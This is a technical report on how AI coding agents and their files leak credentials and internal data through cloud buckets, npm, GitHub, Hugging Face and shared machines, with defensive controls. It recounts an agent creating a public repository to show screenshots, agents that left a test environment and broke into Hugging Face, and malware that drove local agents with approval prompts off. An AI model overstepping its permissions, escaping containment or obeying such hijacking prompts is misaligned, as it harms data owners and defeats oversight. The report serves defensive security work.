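Amiad says Google fixed the flaw before anybody exploited it. Google knew about the general problem by then. *How to combat bucket squatting in five steps* (Amir and Mulugeta, September 2025) had warned Google's customers about attackers who guess the names of future buckets.

The Agentspace flaw also let an attacker change the imported data. An agent that later read the data might give false answers or follow instructions the attacker had hidden there. An attacker may have only seconds to change a file before a service reads it, but a program can do it in time. Unit 42's *Pickle in the Middle* describes a squatting flaw in a Google software development kit for machine learning, where the attacker had about 2.5 seconds between the victim uploading a model file and Google's service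 reading it. The researchers' program replaced the file in 1.4 seconds, and the replacement ran their code when the victim deployed the model.

In March 2026, AWS disclosed that a toolkit for building agents lacked an ownership check, which could likewise let an outsider insert code. Agents that pass files to each other through a bucket should therefore check who owns the bucket before downloading as well as uploading.

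### How many buckets are open

The largest recent count comes from the company Mysterium VPN. *What's Inside the World's Open Buckets* (Zukas, 2026) reports 19.6 billion files in 535,480 buckets that anyone could list, across five cloud providers. Of these files, 685,047 (about one in 29,000) were of types that usually hold credentials, such as `.env` files, private keys and password manager vaults.

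The researchers searched an existing index of open buckets, current as of 25 March 2026, and counted files by name and type without opening any. Their count of credential files could therefore be too high or too low. It includes certificates, which are often public anyway, and `.env` files, some of which may contain only placeholders. It leaves out passwords in ordinary documents, as well as credential files in buckets that let strangers read files but not list them, because the index would not include those buckets.

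Totals also depend heavily on the index. Cyble (2025) found more than 200 billion exposed files across seven providers, about ten times as many as Mysterium. According to SC Media UK's *Widespread Cloud Storage Bucket Misconfiguration Exposes 200B Files*, these were in 660,000 buckets, only 23% more than in the Mysterium count. Zukas says open buckets are accumulating faster than their owners clean them up, but a single snapshot can't show that.

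In *The File That Contained the Keys Has Been Removed*, El Yadmani, Gadyatskaya and Zhauniarovich (2025) used a January 2024 index of 453,296 open buckets to download files of ten types that often contain secrets. They tested the secrets they could check harmlessly and found 215 that worked. This is a minimum, since they tested only some kinds of secret, but it suggests that a count of file names is a poor guide to the number of usable credentials. After they reported the leaks, the owners or providers fixed 95, though some owners closed the bucket without cancelling the secret.

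Neither study counted agent files. The ten file types included `.json`, which Claude Code uses for saved approvals, but not `.jsonl` or `.md`, which it uses for transcripts and notes, so a password in a transcript would be missing from both counts. Someone with access to such an index could make a first estimate of the number of agent files by searching it for `.claude/` and `history.jsonl`.

An attacker can do a lot of damage with a few working credentials. GitGuardian describes an attack that the security firm Sysdig observed in late 2025. The attacker found valid AWS credentials in public buckets that held reference documents for an AI model, and gained administrator rights within eight minutes. The attacker also seems to have used language models during the attack.

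### How strangers find an open bucket

No provider publishes a list of bucket names, so a stranger has to guess a name or find it somewhere. In *Using Honeybuckets to Characterize Cloud Storage Scanning in the Wild*, Izhikevich, Voelker and colleagues set up decoy buckets on Amazon S3 to test which of these happens. The work is from 2022, before coding agents were common.

In the first experiment, they left 112 public buckets open for six months. Some had names such as `teslaproduction`, and others had 16 random characters. The researchers posted half of the random names in places such as GitHub, Pastebin and Twitter, and kept the rest to themselves. These are the average numbers of internet addresses that visited each kind of bucket:

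| Kind of name | Visiting addresses per bucket |
|---|---|
| Company name plus a common word | 195 |
| Random, posted online | 6 |
| Random, not posted | 1 |

Somebody listed the contents of `walmartdownload` within 40 minutes. The first download came after 27 days. Most visitors only checked that a bucket existed or listed its files, but more than 700 addresses tried to download something. The most popular file was a fake list of clients.

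APNIC's *Using honeybuckets to characterize cloud storage scanning in the wild* (2024) describes the second experiment, in which the researchers named 120 buckets after large American companies and put a document with a login for a decoy server in each. Visitors from 182 IP addresses downloaded the document, and eight people or groups tried the login more than 3,000 times between them. According to the document, the password needed three more digits. Three of the eight had evidently read this, because they tried all 1,000 combinations.

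A long random name kept almost everyone away, even without any other protection. The result for posted names is weaker evidence, because the researchers used new accounts that probably had few followers. It may also be out of date. GrayhatWarfare, the index that El Yadmani and colleagues used, grew from roughly 37,000 Amazon buckets in 2021 to 316,000 in January 2024. Its users can search for file names without knowing the name of any bucket, so a random name no longer hides a bucket once the index has found it.

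### What each control stops

A bucket that its owner has opened by mistake and a bucket that belongs to an attacker need different controls:

| Control | Own bucket, opened by mistake | Attacker's bucket |
|---|---|---|
| Account-wide block on public access | Keeps strangers out | No effect |
| Ownership check on every request | No effect | Stops the upload |
| Random name | Makes the bucket hard to find | Makes the name hard to register first |
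| Reserved name | No effect | Attacker can't create the bucket |
| Upload-only role for the agent | Does not keep strangers out, but limits what a thief can do with the agent's credential | No effect unless the role also names the owner's account |
| Expiry rule | Reduces the number of files exposed | No effect, since the attacker can keep copies |

The block on public access overrides any rule that would open a bucket to everyone. AWS turns it on for each new bucket, but an agent with enough permissions can turn it off, for instance when a user complains that a link doesn't work. Setting the block for the whole account and not giving the agent permission to change it prevents this, and signed links still work.

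A program should check who owns the bucket on every request, as AWS's fix does. If it checked only during setup, it would not detect that somebody had later deleted the bucket and a stranger had created a new one with the same name.

Random bucket names need enough randomness to be hard to guess. Amiad, in *Mitigating Bucket Squatting in Google Cloud*, uses eight random bytes, or about 18 billion billion possibilities. The program has to store the name in its settings because it can't regenerate it.

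A bucket name can be predictable and still safe if it is reserved for one customer. Since March 2026, according to AWS's *Amazon S3 introduces account regional namespaces for general purpose buckets* (2026), customers can create buckets in a part of the namespace that belongs to their account alone. The names of these buckets end with the account number, the region and `-an`. AWS's *Namespaces for general purpose buckets* calls this a security best practice, but new buckets go into the shared namespace by default. An organisation can set a policy that blocks the creation of buckets outside its accounts' own namespaces. Google Cloud offers similar protection for buckets named after an internet domain, such as `logs.shop.example`, because the customer must first prove that they control the domain.

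Amiad also recommends emptying old buckets instead of deleting them, so that nobody else can claim their names. For Google Cloud, he suggests a network boundary that stops a project's programs from reaching buckets outside it. This would have blocked the Agentspace attack even before Google knew about the flaw. The boundary can also block legitimate transfers, so he advises testing it first.

An expiry rule deletes files after a set time, 30 days in the case of AWS Security Agent. In the first honeybucket experiment, the average wait before a first download was 78 days, so a 30-day rule might have deleted many of the files before anyone downloaded them. Such a rule helps less when a bucket receives new reports every day, because the bucket always contains the last month's work.

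### A policy for an agent that only uploads

Suppose the shop's agent runs in a temporary container and has to save its reports in a bucket. It never needs to read them back. The owner creates a bucket with a reserved name and gives the agent a role, a separate identity with its own permissions. This is the role's whole policy:

```
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Sid": "UploadReportsOnly",
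      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "s3:PutObject",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::shop-reports-111122223333-us-east-1-an/incoming/*",
      "Condition": {
        "StringEquals": {
          "aws:ResourceAccount": "111122223333"
        }
      }
    }
  ]
}
```

`s3:PutObject` permits file uploads, and `Resource` limits them to the `incoming/` folder of one bucket. AWS denies any action that no policy allows, so the owner doesn't have to add rules against listing and reading.

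The condition requires the bucket to be in the shop's own account. Without it, the policy would match a bucket with the right name regardless of who owned it. The reserved name already prevents squatting here, but the condition also protects buckets with ordinary names. *Bucket Monopoly Attack on AWS Services* (2024) recommends it for that purpose.

| What the agent tries to do | Result |
|---|---|
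| Upload `incoming/deploy-failure.md` | Works |
| Upload a file outside `incoming/` | Refused |
| List the bucket | Refused |
| Download a report, including its own | Refused |
| Delete a report | Refused |
| Upload another file called `incoming/deploy-failure.md` | Works, and replaces the first |

The last row shows a weakness, because a confused agent, or someone who stole its credential, could overwrite earlier reports. The owner can turn on versioning, which keeps the old version of a file when a new one is written. The expiry rule must then also cover old versions, or they will stay in the bucket indefinitely.

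The agent should upload with `aws s3 cp`, which copies a single file. The `aws s3 sync` command would fail because it first lists the bucket to see what has changed, and the agent's policy doesn't allow listing. A user who sees that error should switch to `aws s3 cp` rather than change the policy.

The people who read the reports need a second role that can list and download them. AWS Security Agent similarly separates uploading from reading. A developer's login needs only `s3:PutObject` on the bucket to send code for scanning, and the service reads the archive with its own role. This separation helps little if the agent can also reach the developer's everyday AWS credentials, which on a laptop are often in a file in the home folder. The container should hold only the upload role's credentials, preferably temporary ones.

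## Agent files in public repositories and packages

Agent files get into public repositories and packages when a developer publishes a project without noticing that the files are still in it, or when an agent publishes them itself because it needs somewhere to put them to finish its task. Developers can catch their own accidents by checking the files before they publish, but when an agent publishes on its own, there may be no human review.

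### How git chooses files

Git saves a project as a series of commits. To include a new file in a commit, somebody must first add it, for example with `git add report.md`. Many people instead type `git add .`, which adds everything in the folder that no rule excludes, including hidden folders. Once a file is added, git tracks it, and `git add .` also picks up later changes to it. Pushing uploads the commits to a site such as GitHub, where anyone can read them if the repository is public.

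Rules that exclude files from git can be in a project's `.gitignore` file or in a user's global excludes. The `.gitignore` file is copied with the project, so it works for everyone who has a copy. Global excludes apply to all of the user's repositories on one computer. Neither affects files that git already tracks.

Claude Code saves "don't ask again" approvals, which sometimes contain keys, in `.claude/settings.local.json`, and uses git's global excludes to ignore that file. According to Slashdot's *Claude Code's 'Don't Ask Again' File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026), Claude Code adds the ignore rule the first time it writes the file in a git repository, but never changes the project's own `.gitignore`. The rule therefore doesn't help if someone commits the project from a computer that lacks it. It may also be missing if the folder became a repository only after Claude Code wrote the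 file.

Deleting a file from a repository means making a new commit without it. The earlier commits still contain the file, because git exists partly to let people go back to them. Suppose the invented shop's developer commits the settings file with the key `sk-test-4471` in it, notices the next day, and deletes the file. Anyone with a copy of the repository can still do this:

```
$ git log --oneline -- .claude/settings.local.json
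9c2e1f7 Remove local settings
4a81b30 Fix failing tests

$ git show 4a81b30:.claude/settings.local.json
```

After an owner deletes a settings file containing a key from a repository, `git log` still lists the commits that changed the file, and `git show` can print the earlier version with the key. A commit message such as "Remove local settings" helps a stranger find the right commit. The owner can rewrite the history to leave the file out, but forks and other people's copies keep the old commits. Endor Labs' *Secrets in AI-Generated Code* (2026) warns that a credential may still exist elsewhere after its owner uploads a clean history.

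### How npm chooses files

npm is the main public registry for JavaScript packages, which are bundles of code that other programmers can install with one command. `npm publish` packs files from the project folder into an archive and uploads it. npm doesn't check which files git tracks, so a file can be absent from a project's GitHub repository and present in its npm package.

A developer can use the `files` field of `package.json` to list what the archive includes, or an `.npmignore` file to list what it leaves out. If a project has neither, npm uses the project's `.gitignore`. npm never reads the user's global git excludes, so the rule that Claude Code adds there doesn't affect npm, even on the same computer.

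This table shows what a rule against the settings file does in each place, assuming that git doesn't track the file yet:

| Where the rule is | git on this computer | git on other computers | npm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global git excludes | Keeps the file out | No effect | No effect |
| The project's `.gitignore` | Keeps the file out | Keeps the file out | Keeps the file out if there is no `.npmignore` or `files` list |
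| `.npmignore` | No effect | No effect | Keeps the file out |
| `files` in `package.json` | No effect | No effect | Keeps out nearly everything that isn't on the list |

Lakera recommends adding `.claude/` to `.npmignore` as a one-line fix. This is right for a project that already has an `.npmignore`, but creating one makes npm stop using `.gitignore`. If `.gitignore` was the only thing keeping `.env` out of the package, the next release will include `.env` and any passwords in it. A developer who creates an `.npmignore` should also copy the rules from `.gitignore` into it.

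Lakera also recommends adding `.claude/` to `.gitignore`. Teams that share settings through that folder can exclude only `.claude/settings.local.json` instead.

### Settings files in npm packages

Lakera wrote a program to measure how often the settings file reaches npm. It followed the registry's public feed of changes, downloaded each new or updated package and checked it for the file. Of about 46,500 packages, 428 (0.9%) contained the file. Credentials appeared in 33 of these files (about one in 13), from 30 packages.

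Some of the credentials were email addresses and passwords for test accounts on a developer's own machine. Others were more serious, such as GitHub tokens, Telegram bot tokens, and keys for services in everyday use. One approval contained a developer's npm username, password and email address. TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) calls the credentials "live", but Lakera's own report doesn't.

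The npm logins and tokens in leaked agent files could do the most harm. A thief who has one may be able to publish a new version of the developer's package containing malicious code, and people who update the package would then install that code, even if they have never used an agent.

Lakera says that published archives are permanent. npm lets owners withdraw a version in some circumstances, but this doesn't delete copies that other people have already downloaded. Deprecating a version only discourages people from installing it. Lakera therefore advises developers to treat an exposed credential as stolen from the moment of publication, no matter when they discover the exposure.

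### Settings files on GitHub

Apiiro, a software security company, searched public GitHub repositories for the same file between 1 and 3 November 2026. IT Post's *「次から聞かないで」で鍵まで保存。Claude Codeの設定ファイルから秘密情報2,539件、Apiiroが公表* (2026) gives the figures:

| Where Apiiro looked | Secrets |
|---|---|
| 104,185 current copies of `settings.local.json` | 1,379, in 1,122 files |
| Older versions of that file, in git history | 734 more |
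| Shared `settings.json` files, transcripts and other places | 426 more |
| Total, in 1,994 repositories | 2,539 |

The 426 is the total minus the rows above it. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) gives 1,122 as the number of secrets in the local settings files, but 1,122 is the number of files. The 1,160 secrets it reports from history, shared settings and transcripts match the last two rows before the total.

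About a third of the secrets existed only in older versions of the files. Some owners had presumably deleted these and thought that had fixed the problem. In half of the repositories whose current files still contained secrets, the file had been public for at least 217 days, and in 118 it had been public for more than a year. Other people had forked 74 of the repositories, and 211 of those forks contained the same secrets.

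Apiiro counted a value as a secret if it matched the format of a known provider's keys (636 cases) or was a password or token next to the address of a public server (743 cases). It didn't test whether any of them worked. One company it notified confirmed that its key had worked, but some of the others may have expired. The method also misses many passwords for internal systems. It would probably have missed the invented shop's `maple-4471`, because `db.internal` isn't a public address.

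More than a third of the 1,379 secrets, including 379 database passwords, would give direct access to a database. The secrets also included 43 logins for public servers and 23 AWS keys. The owners included at least 63 organisations. The most serious finds were an administrator's cloud key belonging to a database company and the owner's password for a database of medical records.

Long settings files are the riskiest, because each saved approval makes the file longer and may contain a secret. KIberblick's *Claude Code speichert Passwörter in Freigaben* (2026) reports that one in ten files over 8 kilobytes contained a secret, compared with fewer than one in 500 files under 500 bytes. Someone with dozens of old projects to check can start with the largest settings files.

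About 1.1% of the settings files on GitHub contained secrets, compared with 7.7% of those on npm. Part of the difference may come from how secrets were counted, since Lakera included logins for local test accounts, most of which Apiiro's definition would exclude. People who publish packages may also run more commands that need a token. With only 33 files on the npm side and no common definition of a secret, neither percentage is a good estimate of the chance that a typical developer's file contains one.

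Apiiro compared 16 coding agents and found only one, Claude Code, that writes complete approved commands into a project file by default. Apiiro reproduced this with two recent Claude models, so changing the model doesn't help.

Users of other agents can still publish keys in instruction files. Radware's *The New .env* found live keys in files such as `CLAUDE.md` and `AGENTS.md`, repeatedly in notes on how to fix an "API key invalid" error. Teams commit these files on purpose, so an ignore rule can't help, and somebody has to keep the keys out of the text.

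### Who committed the files?

Boris Cherny, Anthropic's head of Claude Code, replied to the findings on the discussion site Hacker News on 7 November. He wrote that Claude Code makes git ignore the settings file when creating it, "so in this case the files were manually created and checked in". He also recommended secret scanning and auto mode, which is now Claude Code's default and doesn't require users to maintain lists of approved commands.

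Claude appears to have often committed the file itself. In 539 of the 1,105 repositories that Apiiro traced, the file had been changed by a commit listing Claude as a co-author, which Claude Code normally adds to the commits it makes. Claude may not have been the first to commit the file, since git would include an already tracked file in later commits no matter who made them. But the file could have been committed without anyone creating it by hand, because Claude Code's rule isn't copied with the project.

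People also commit the file by accident. A post by ironPeak describes approving command after command with barely a glance, then finding the settings file and its secrets in a repository. The post introduces `claudleak`, a tool that searches GitHub for such files.

Cherny said that Claude Code had never removed secrets from saved approvals, and that Anthropic was looking into ways to prevent the leaks, such as adding basic secret scanning to Claude Code and making auto mode catch the problem. When a reader pointed out that secrets can also leak in auto mode if it prompts the user about a sensitive command, he answered "good catch". IT Post found no release date for a fix.

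According to Slashdot, a user had already reported the problem on Anthropic's issue tracker in August 2025, and an automated program closed the report in January 2026 after 60 days without activity. Three more reports followed, and Anthropic replied to none of them.

### Screenshots that agents published for reviewers

Agents have also published files on purpose, to show their work to colleagues of the developer using them. Glow's *PixelLeak* reports over 13,000 images of internal work in public GitHub repositories, from developers at more than 300 organisations. Corvin (2026), in *AI agents leak 13K screenshots from 343 tech firms*, gives the exact number as 343. Glow is the security company whose researcher reported the bucket flaws in AWS Security Agent.

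The images were for pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project that colleagues review before accepting. If a change affects how a page looks, reviewers want to see the page before and after. A person can add the pictures in a web browser, but agents usually use `gh`, GitHub's command-line tool, which could add only text until 1 September 2026. Developers had been asking for image uploads since 2020, according to The Hacker News' *AI Coding Agents Exposed 13,000 Internal Images, Including Billing Records, on GitHub* (2026).

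Glow reproduced the problem in its laboratory, using Claude Code with the model Opus 5 and a private repository containing a Minesweeper game:

1. The developer asked the agent to change the colour of the game's header and show the result.
2. The agent made the change, but couldn't attach its two screenshots to the pull request.
3. It considered storing them in the private repository. It rejected this because the pictures would appear broken in the pull request, and because the repository was supposed to contain nothing but `index.html`.
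4. It created a public repository called `pr-assets`, uploaded the screenshots and linked to them from the pull request.

A public repository was not the only way to meet both requirements, although the agent said it was in its recorded reasoning. The agent could have left the screenshots on the developer's computer and explained where they were, or put them in a second private repository and given the reviewers ordinary links and access. But the task was to show the reviewers the screenshots, and a public repository did that without further help from the developer.

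In 93% of the cases Glow found, the images were in a repository under an employee's own username. A company's security team usually checks the company's own GitHub account, so it would miss these images. At one manufacturer with more than 100,000 employees, an agent checked a fix to a billing screen and published screenshots showing a utility company's billing records. The screenshots were still public when Glow contacted the manufacturer. At a financial firm, the images included a screen for withdrawing a named client's dollars.

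Developers at about a third of the organisations used an existing workaround called gitshot, a small open-source tool that uploads screenshots for code reviews to a public place. At several large organisations, the agent had found gitshot on its own. The 13,000 images may therefore include some that people published with the tool, though Glow presents the leak as the work of agents.

At one software company, several engineers' agents started publishing screenshots in early July. Within a week, over a dozen agents had turned this into a skill that they were meant to use on every task. They uploaded over a thousand screenshots and recordings, with written summaries of features that were still weeks or months from release. Updating `gh` won't necessarily stop this, because the skill will still contain the instruction to use a public repository until somebody edits or deletes it.

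Glow sells software meant to prevent such leaks, and it hasn't published how it found or counted the images or said whether outsiders downloaded any. The laboratory test is easier to judge because it shows each step by which a harmless request can end in a public repository. The test covers only one agent and one model, but Glow says the agents in the real cases used several models.

### Stolen files on Hugging Face

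The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had left the environment in which OpenAI was testing them. During the break-in they needed somewhere to put their tools and the files they stole, and they used public repositories on Hugging Face itself. HiddenLayer's *Dead Drops in Public* (2026) analyses two of these. (A dead drop is a place where one person leaves something for another to collect.)

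The AI security company HiddenLayer ran a program that monitored public sources for threats. The program listed 544 objects in the two repositories and retrieved 510 of them without logging in. The agents had uploaded them over about eight and a half hours on 11 and 12 July, so the objects cover only part of an attack that lasted several days.

One of the files contained 55 configurations from Hugging Face's cluster. They described in detail the systems that had been reached, including how an internal service created tokens for the company's source code, what those tokens permitted, and which products connected internal systems to outside ones.

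The agents also published five files they had copied from an earlier security test by another AI agent, including its transcript, private strategy notes and error log. An agent that steals a working directory can therefore expose the work of somebody who had kept it private.

HiddenLayer couldn't read some of the uploads because they were encrypted. The agents encrypted their search results but left many status messages readable, and these contained the names of internal systems. The repositories also exposed several credentials, including a temporary AWS one that still worked when the agents uploaded it.

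HiddenLayer's times make it possible to estimate how long a stranger could have used the AWS credential:

| Event | Time (UTC) |
|---|---|
| AWS issued the credential | 18:01:45 on 11 July |
| The agents uploaded it, two to three hours later | Between about 20:02 and 21:02 |
| The credential expired | 00:13 on 12 July |

It was therefore public and usable for between 3 hours 11 minutes and 4 hours 11 minutes, or about half to two thirds of its life of just over six hours, unless somebody cancelled it early. A stranger who found the repository would have needed only a few minutes to use it. In the experiment with fake Amazon keys on honeypots, somebody tried two sets of keys about ten seconds after taking them.

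A database credential in the same repositories had no expiry date, so it would have worked until somebody changed it. This is a good reason to use short-lived credentials, although even those can be public for most of the time they are valid.

Closing the repositories doesn't remove every copy, because Hugging Face sends uploads to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service whose subscribers can still download these files. HiddenLayer reported the credentials to the affected party and left them out of its publication. It says its analysis can't independently prove where the files came from, though it collected them itself and they were consistent with each other.

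### Which controls would have stopped which case

| Control | Settings file on npm | Settings file on GitHub | Screenshots | Stolen files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the files to publish | Stops it | Stops it if git doesn't track the file yet | No effect | No effect |
| Inspect the files before release | Stops it if the check looks for the file | Stops it if the check looks for the file | No effect, because the agent skips the check | No effect |
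| Agent account that can't create public repositories | No effect | No effect | Stops it if the agent has no other login | Unreliable |
| Approved private place for attachments | No effect | No effect | Removes the reason for publishing | No effect |

The safest way to publish an npm package is to name what belongs in it:

```
{
  "name": "shop-tools",
  "version": "1.4.0",
  "files": ["dist/"]
}
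```

npm then packs the `dist/` folder and a few files that it always includes, such as `package.json` and the licence. Such a list would have kept the settings file out of all 30 packages in which Lakera found credentials, provided that it didn't name the `.claude` folder or the whole project. It also covers files that nobody thought of, such as the invented shop's `deploy-failure.md`. The equivalent in git is to add files by name, for example `git add src/cart.js`, instead of typing `git add .`. This is slower, and people will forget, so the project should also have a `.gitignore` rule for the settings file. If git already tracks the file, `git rm --cached .claude/settings.local.json` makes it stop without deleting the file from the disk.

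Running `npm pack --dry-run` before a release lists the files the package would contain, without uploading anything. A person may overlook one hidden file among hundreds, so it's better to have the release script run the command and stop if the list includes `.claude/` or `.codex/`. In a repository, `git ls-files .claude` lists the files in that folder that git tracks.

A secret scanner can search the files' contents, but it shouldn't be the only check. IT Post reports that Apiiro ran two common scanners on the 1,122 settings files with secrets. Gitleaks flagged 564, TruffleHog flagged 643, and both missed 215. Together they caught 907 files (81%), but either scanner alone would have missed more than 40%. Passwords inside ordinary commands are hard to recognise because they can look like any other word, and text scanners can't read screenshots.

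An agent can also scan its changes for secrets before it commits them. GitHub (2026) introduced this in March as a preview, through a tool server. The agent runs the scan when told to in a prompt or in its instructions, so a team that wants a scan every time has to include it in the standing instructions.

The agent needs its own login to keep it from publishing screenshots. On GitHub, a token can be limited to the project's repository, with no permission to create others. Banning public repositories in the company's GitHub organization wouldn't have been enough, because 93% of Glow's cases were in personal accounts. GitHub also offers companies managed accounts, which can't publish anything publicly. Neither the token nor the managed account works if the agent can still use the developer's personal login on the same computer.

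*AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (Markovic, 2026) quotes Glow's advice that security teams, not individual developers, should configure how agents work, including whether they may work unattended. If an agent has to ask before it creates a repository, the developer has a chance to refuse. According to *Nobody attacked. The AI agent published the screenshots itself* (Heaton, 2026), developers instead saw a tidy before-and-after comparison in the pull request and no sign of a problem.

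An agent should have an approved private place for attachments. Otherwise, blocking public repositories could push it towards another workaround, such as a public image-hosting site. The current version of `gh` provides a private place for pull request attachments, and a private bucket with signed links would work for other tasks. The standing instructions can include a rule to use that place and, if the upload fails, to leave the files on the disk and tell the developer. The lab agent would probably have followed such a rule, since it was looking for any way to show two pictures to a reviewer.

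None of these controls would have reliably stopped the agents that broke into Hugging Face. They were already using systems and credentials that nobody had given them, so if their own accounts had been limited, they could have tried others. Stopping them depended on the testers blocking their internet access and on the affected companies revoking their leaked credentials.

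## Shared access on one machine and between agents

People and programs on the same machine may be able to read an agent's files without the files ever reaching a website, a bucket or a public repository. Four kinds of reader matter here:

- another user of the machine, such as a colleague with an account on the same server
- another program running under the same account as the agent, such as a malicious package
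- another agent working in the same folder
- a service that copies the folder or passes it on, such as a backup, a synchronisation program or a container

File permissions can keep other users out, but they do little against the other three.

### Who may open a file

On Linux and macOS, every file has an owner and belongs to a group of accounts. The system keeps separate permissions for the owner, the group and everyone else. Each set of permissions is written as a digit, the sum of 4 for reading, 2 for writing and 1 for executing. Mode 644 lets the owner read and write a file and all other accounts only read it. Mode 600 lets only the owner read or write it.

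Read permission on a folder lets a user list the names in it, and execute permission lets them reach the files inside. A private folder therefore has mode 700, which gives its owner full access and other users none. An administrator can still open files whatever their mode. Windows uses a different permission system.

A program requests a mode when it creates a file. The system then removes any permissions listed in the umask, a setting that each program inherits from the one that started it. These are the results for three umasks:

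| The program requests | Umask 022 | Umask 077 | Umask 000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 666, usual for a file | 644 | 600 | 666 |
| 777, usual for a folder | 755 | 700 | 777 |
| 600, for a private file | 600 | 600 | 600 |

The most common umask is 022, which stops other users from changing a new file but not from reading it. A program can prevent both by creating the file with mode 600, because a umask can only remove permissions.

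### An example with two users

Suppose the invented shop's developer runs an agent on a server that an intern also uses. The agent program keeps its transcripts in `/home/dev/.agent`, and one of them contains the database password `maple-4471`. The umask is 022, and the program requests the usual modes:

```
drwxr-xr-x   755   /home/dev
drwxr-xr-x   755   /home/dev/.agent
-rw-r--r--   644   /home/dev/.agent/session.jsonl
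```

The letters are how `ls -l` shows a mode. A `d` marks a folder, and the rest are the permissions of the owner, the group and everyone else, with a dash for each one that is missing. From their own account, the intern can run `grep postgres /home/dev/.agent/session.jsonl` and get the line with the password. The developer then types:

```
$ chmod 700 ~/.agent
$ chmod 600 ~/.agent/session.jsonl
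```

The folder now has mode 700 and the transcript has mode 600, so the intern's command fails with "Permission denied". If the intern has already seen the password, the developer still has to change it.

Either command would have protected the transcript:

| Folder | Transcript | Can the intern list the folder? | Can the intern read the transcript? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 755 | 644 | Yes | Yes |
| 755 | 600 | Yes | No |
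| 700 | 644 | No | No |
| 700 | 600 | No | No |

It's still worth setting private permissions on both the folder and the transcript. The folder's permissions also protect files that the program creates later, while the transcript's own mode protects it if somebody moves it to another folder. Vist233 (2026) proposed a change to Google's Gemini CLI on similar grounds. Gemini CLI's logs of background commands had mode 644, and only the folder's mode of 700 kept other users out.

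### OpenClaw's readable transcripts

OpenClaw had the problem in this example until February 2026. It stored each transcript in a JSONL file and created the file without specifying a mode. OpenClaw runs on Node.js, where the default mode for new files is 666 before the umask is applied, so a umask of 022 produced transcripts with mode 644.

According to GitHub's *GHSA-VR7J-G7JV-H5MP* (2026), the advisory for what became CVE-2026-33572, other users and processes on a shared machine could read these transcripts, including any secrets in tool output. Whether they could depended on the umask and the machine. A private home folder would have blocked access, and on a single-user laptop there was usually no one else to read the files. But a web server running under its own account counts as another user, so the flaw also removed a protection for transcripts that ended up in a web root.

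The fix is short. The developers brandonwise and sebslight, in *fix(security): create session transcript files with 0o600 permissions*, changed the two places where OpenClaw created transcripts. Simplified, the change looks like this:

```
before:  writeFile(path, text, "utf-8")
after:   writeFile(path, text, { encoding: "utf-8", mode: 0o600 })
```

A requested mode applies only to new files, so upgrading did not change the permissions on existing transcripts. The developers therefore extended `openclaw security audit --fix` to repair them. Their test sets a transcript's mode to 644, runs the repair and checks that the mode is now 600.

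Versions up to 2026.2.15 have the flaw, and 2026.2.17 was the first without it. OSV's *CVE-2026-33572* (2026) rates its severity at 6.8 out of 10. GitHub's advisory doesn't mention any attacks that used it. Anyone who ran an old version on a shared server should run the repair command and change any credentials in the transcripts.

### Temporary folders and memory files

Every user of a Linux machine can create files in `/tmp`. Users can't delete or rename one another's files there, but they can read any whose mode allows it. If they can predict the name of a file or folder that somebody else's program will create, they can also create it first, as in bucket squatting.

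Claude Code's `/copy` command had both weaknesses. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-46406* (2026), it saved the model's response as `/tmp/claude/response.md`, with mode 644 in a folder with mode 755, so every user could read it. Another user could also create the folder first and put in it a symbolic link named `response.md`, which would redirect programs to another file. When the victim ran `/copy`, Claude Code would follow the link and overwrite whichever of the victim's files the attacker had chosen. Anthropic fixed this in version 2.1.128.

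The flaw's severity depends on what an agent's response may contain. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-46406* rates it 6.8 out of 10, compared with NIST's 6.1, partly because responses might contain keys, credentials and code. Red Hat's reasoning seems right, since agents often repeat what they read.

Predictable names caused a worse problem in Pi, a small open-source coding agent. When a user ran Pi with a temporary extension, it looked for the extension's code at a predictable place in the temporary folder. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-54328* describes how another user could put their own code there in advance, which Pi would run under the victim's account, letting that user read everything the victim could.

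Pi also left its login file, `auth.json`, briefly readable while writing it. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-54327* (2026), users were less exposed if Pi's state directory was private to their account, because an attacker needed access to the directory to reach the file. Version 0.78.1 fixed both flaws. For people who couldn't upgrade at once, GitHub's *GHSA-r95r-rj6r-c39x* (2026) recommends making the directory and file private and setting a umask of 077.

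Anthropic's toolkits for building programs with Claude had a similar flaw in how they handled memory files. The Python version requested mode 666 for these files. On a normal machine other users could read them, but NVD's *CVE-2026-34450* says that many Docker images have a looser umask, which let other users write to them too. Somebody who can edit a memory file can influence what the agent does next. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 0.87.0. The TypeScript version relied on Node.js's defaults, as OpenClaw had, and OSV's *CVE-2026-41686* lists version 0.91.1 as the fix.

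The safe way to use `/tmp` is to create a folder with a random name and mode 700, which the command `mktemp -d` does. Users can also set the umask to 077 before starting an agent, which keeps other accounts out of files that the agent and its tools create without requesting a stricter mode. But colleagues and web servers then can't read new project files until somebody changes the files' modes.

### Why permissions don't stop a malicious package

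When a developer installs a package, its code normally runs under the developer's account. The operating system therefore lets the code open transcripts the developer owns, even if they are set to mode 600, which only restricts other accounts.

The best-known early case involving agents is the attack on Nx, a tool for building JavaScript projects with about four million downloads a week. Strumpflohner, in *S1ngularity*, gives the Nx team's account. On 26 August 2025, attackers used a flaw in the project's automated build to steal its npm publishing token, and published malicious versions for four hours. Docker, the company behind the container program, describes what happened on a developer's machine:

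1. npm finished installing the package and automatically ran a script called `telemetry.js`. The script stopped if the machine used Windows.
2. The script searched for `.env` files, private keys, cloud settings, npm and GitHub tokens, and cryptocurrency wallets.
3. It looked for Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Amazon Q. If it found one, it started the agent with the option that turns off approval prompts.
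4. Its prompt told the agent to search the home folder, up to eight levels deep, and write the location of each interesting file into `/tmp/inventory.txt`. The agent was not to use `sudo`, which runs commands as an administrator, because a password request might have alerted the developer.
5. The script uploaded the stolen data to a new public repository in the developer's own GitHub account.

The attackers then used stolen GitHub tokens to make private repositories public. GitGuardian counted 2,349 different secrets in 1,079 repositories, and more than 1,100 still worked when it checked.

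StepSecurity calls this the first known malware to use developers' AI command-line tools. The agents made the search easier, but the script could read the same files without them. It was looking for ordinary credentials, and the file names that Docker quotes from the prompt don't include transcripts or agents' logins. Within a year, other malware was looking for transcripts and agents' logins too.

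### Malware that collects agent files

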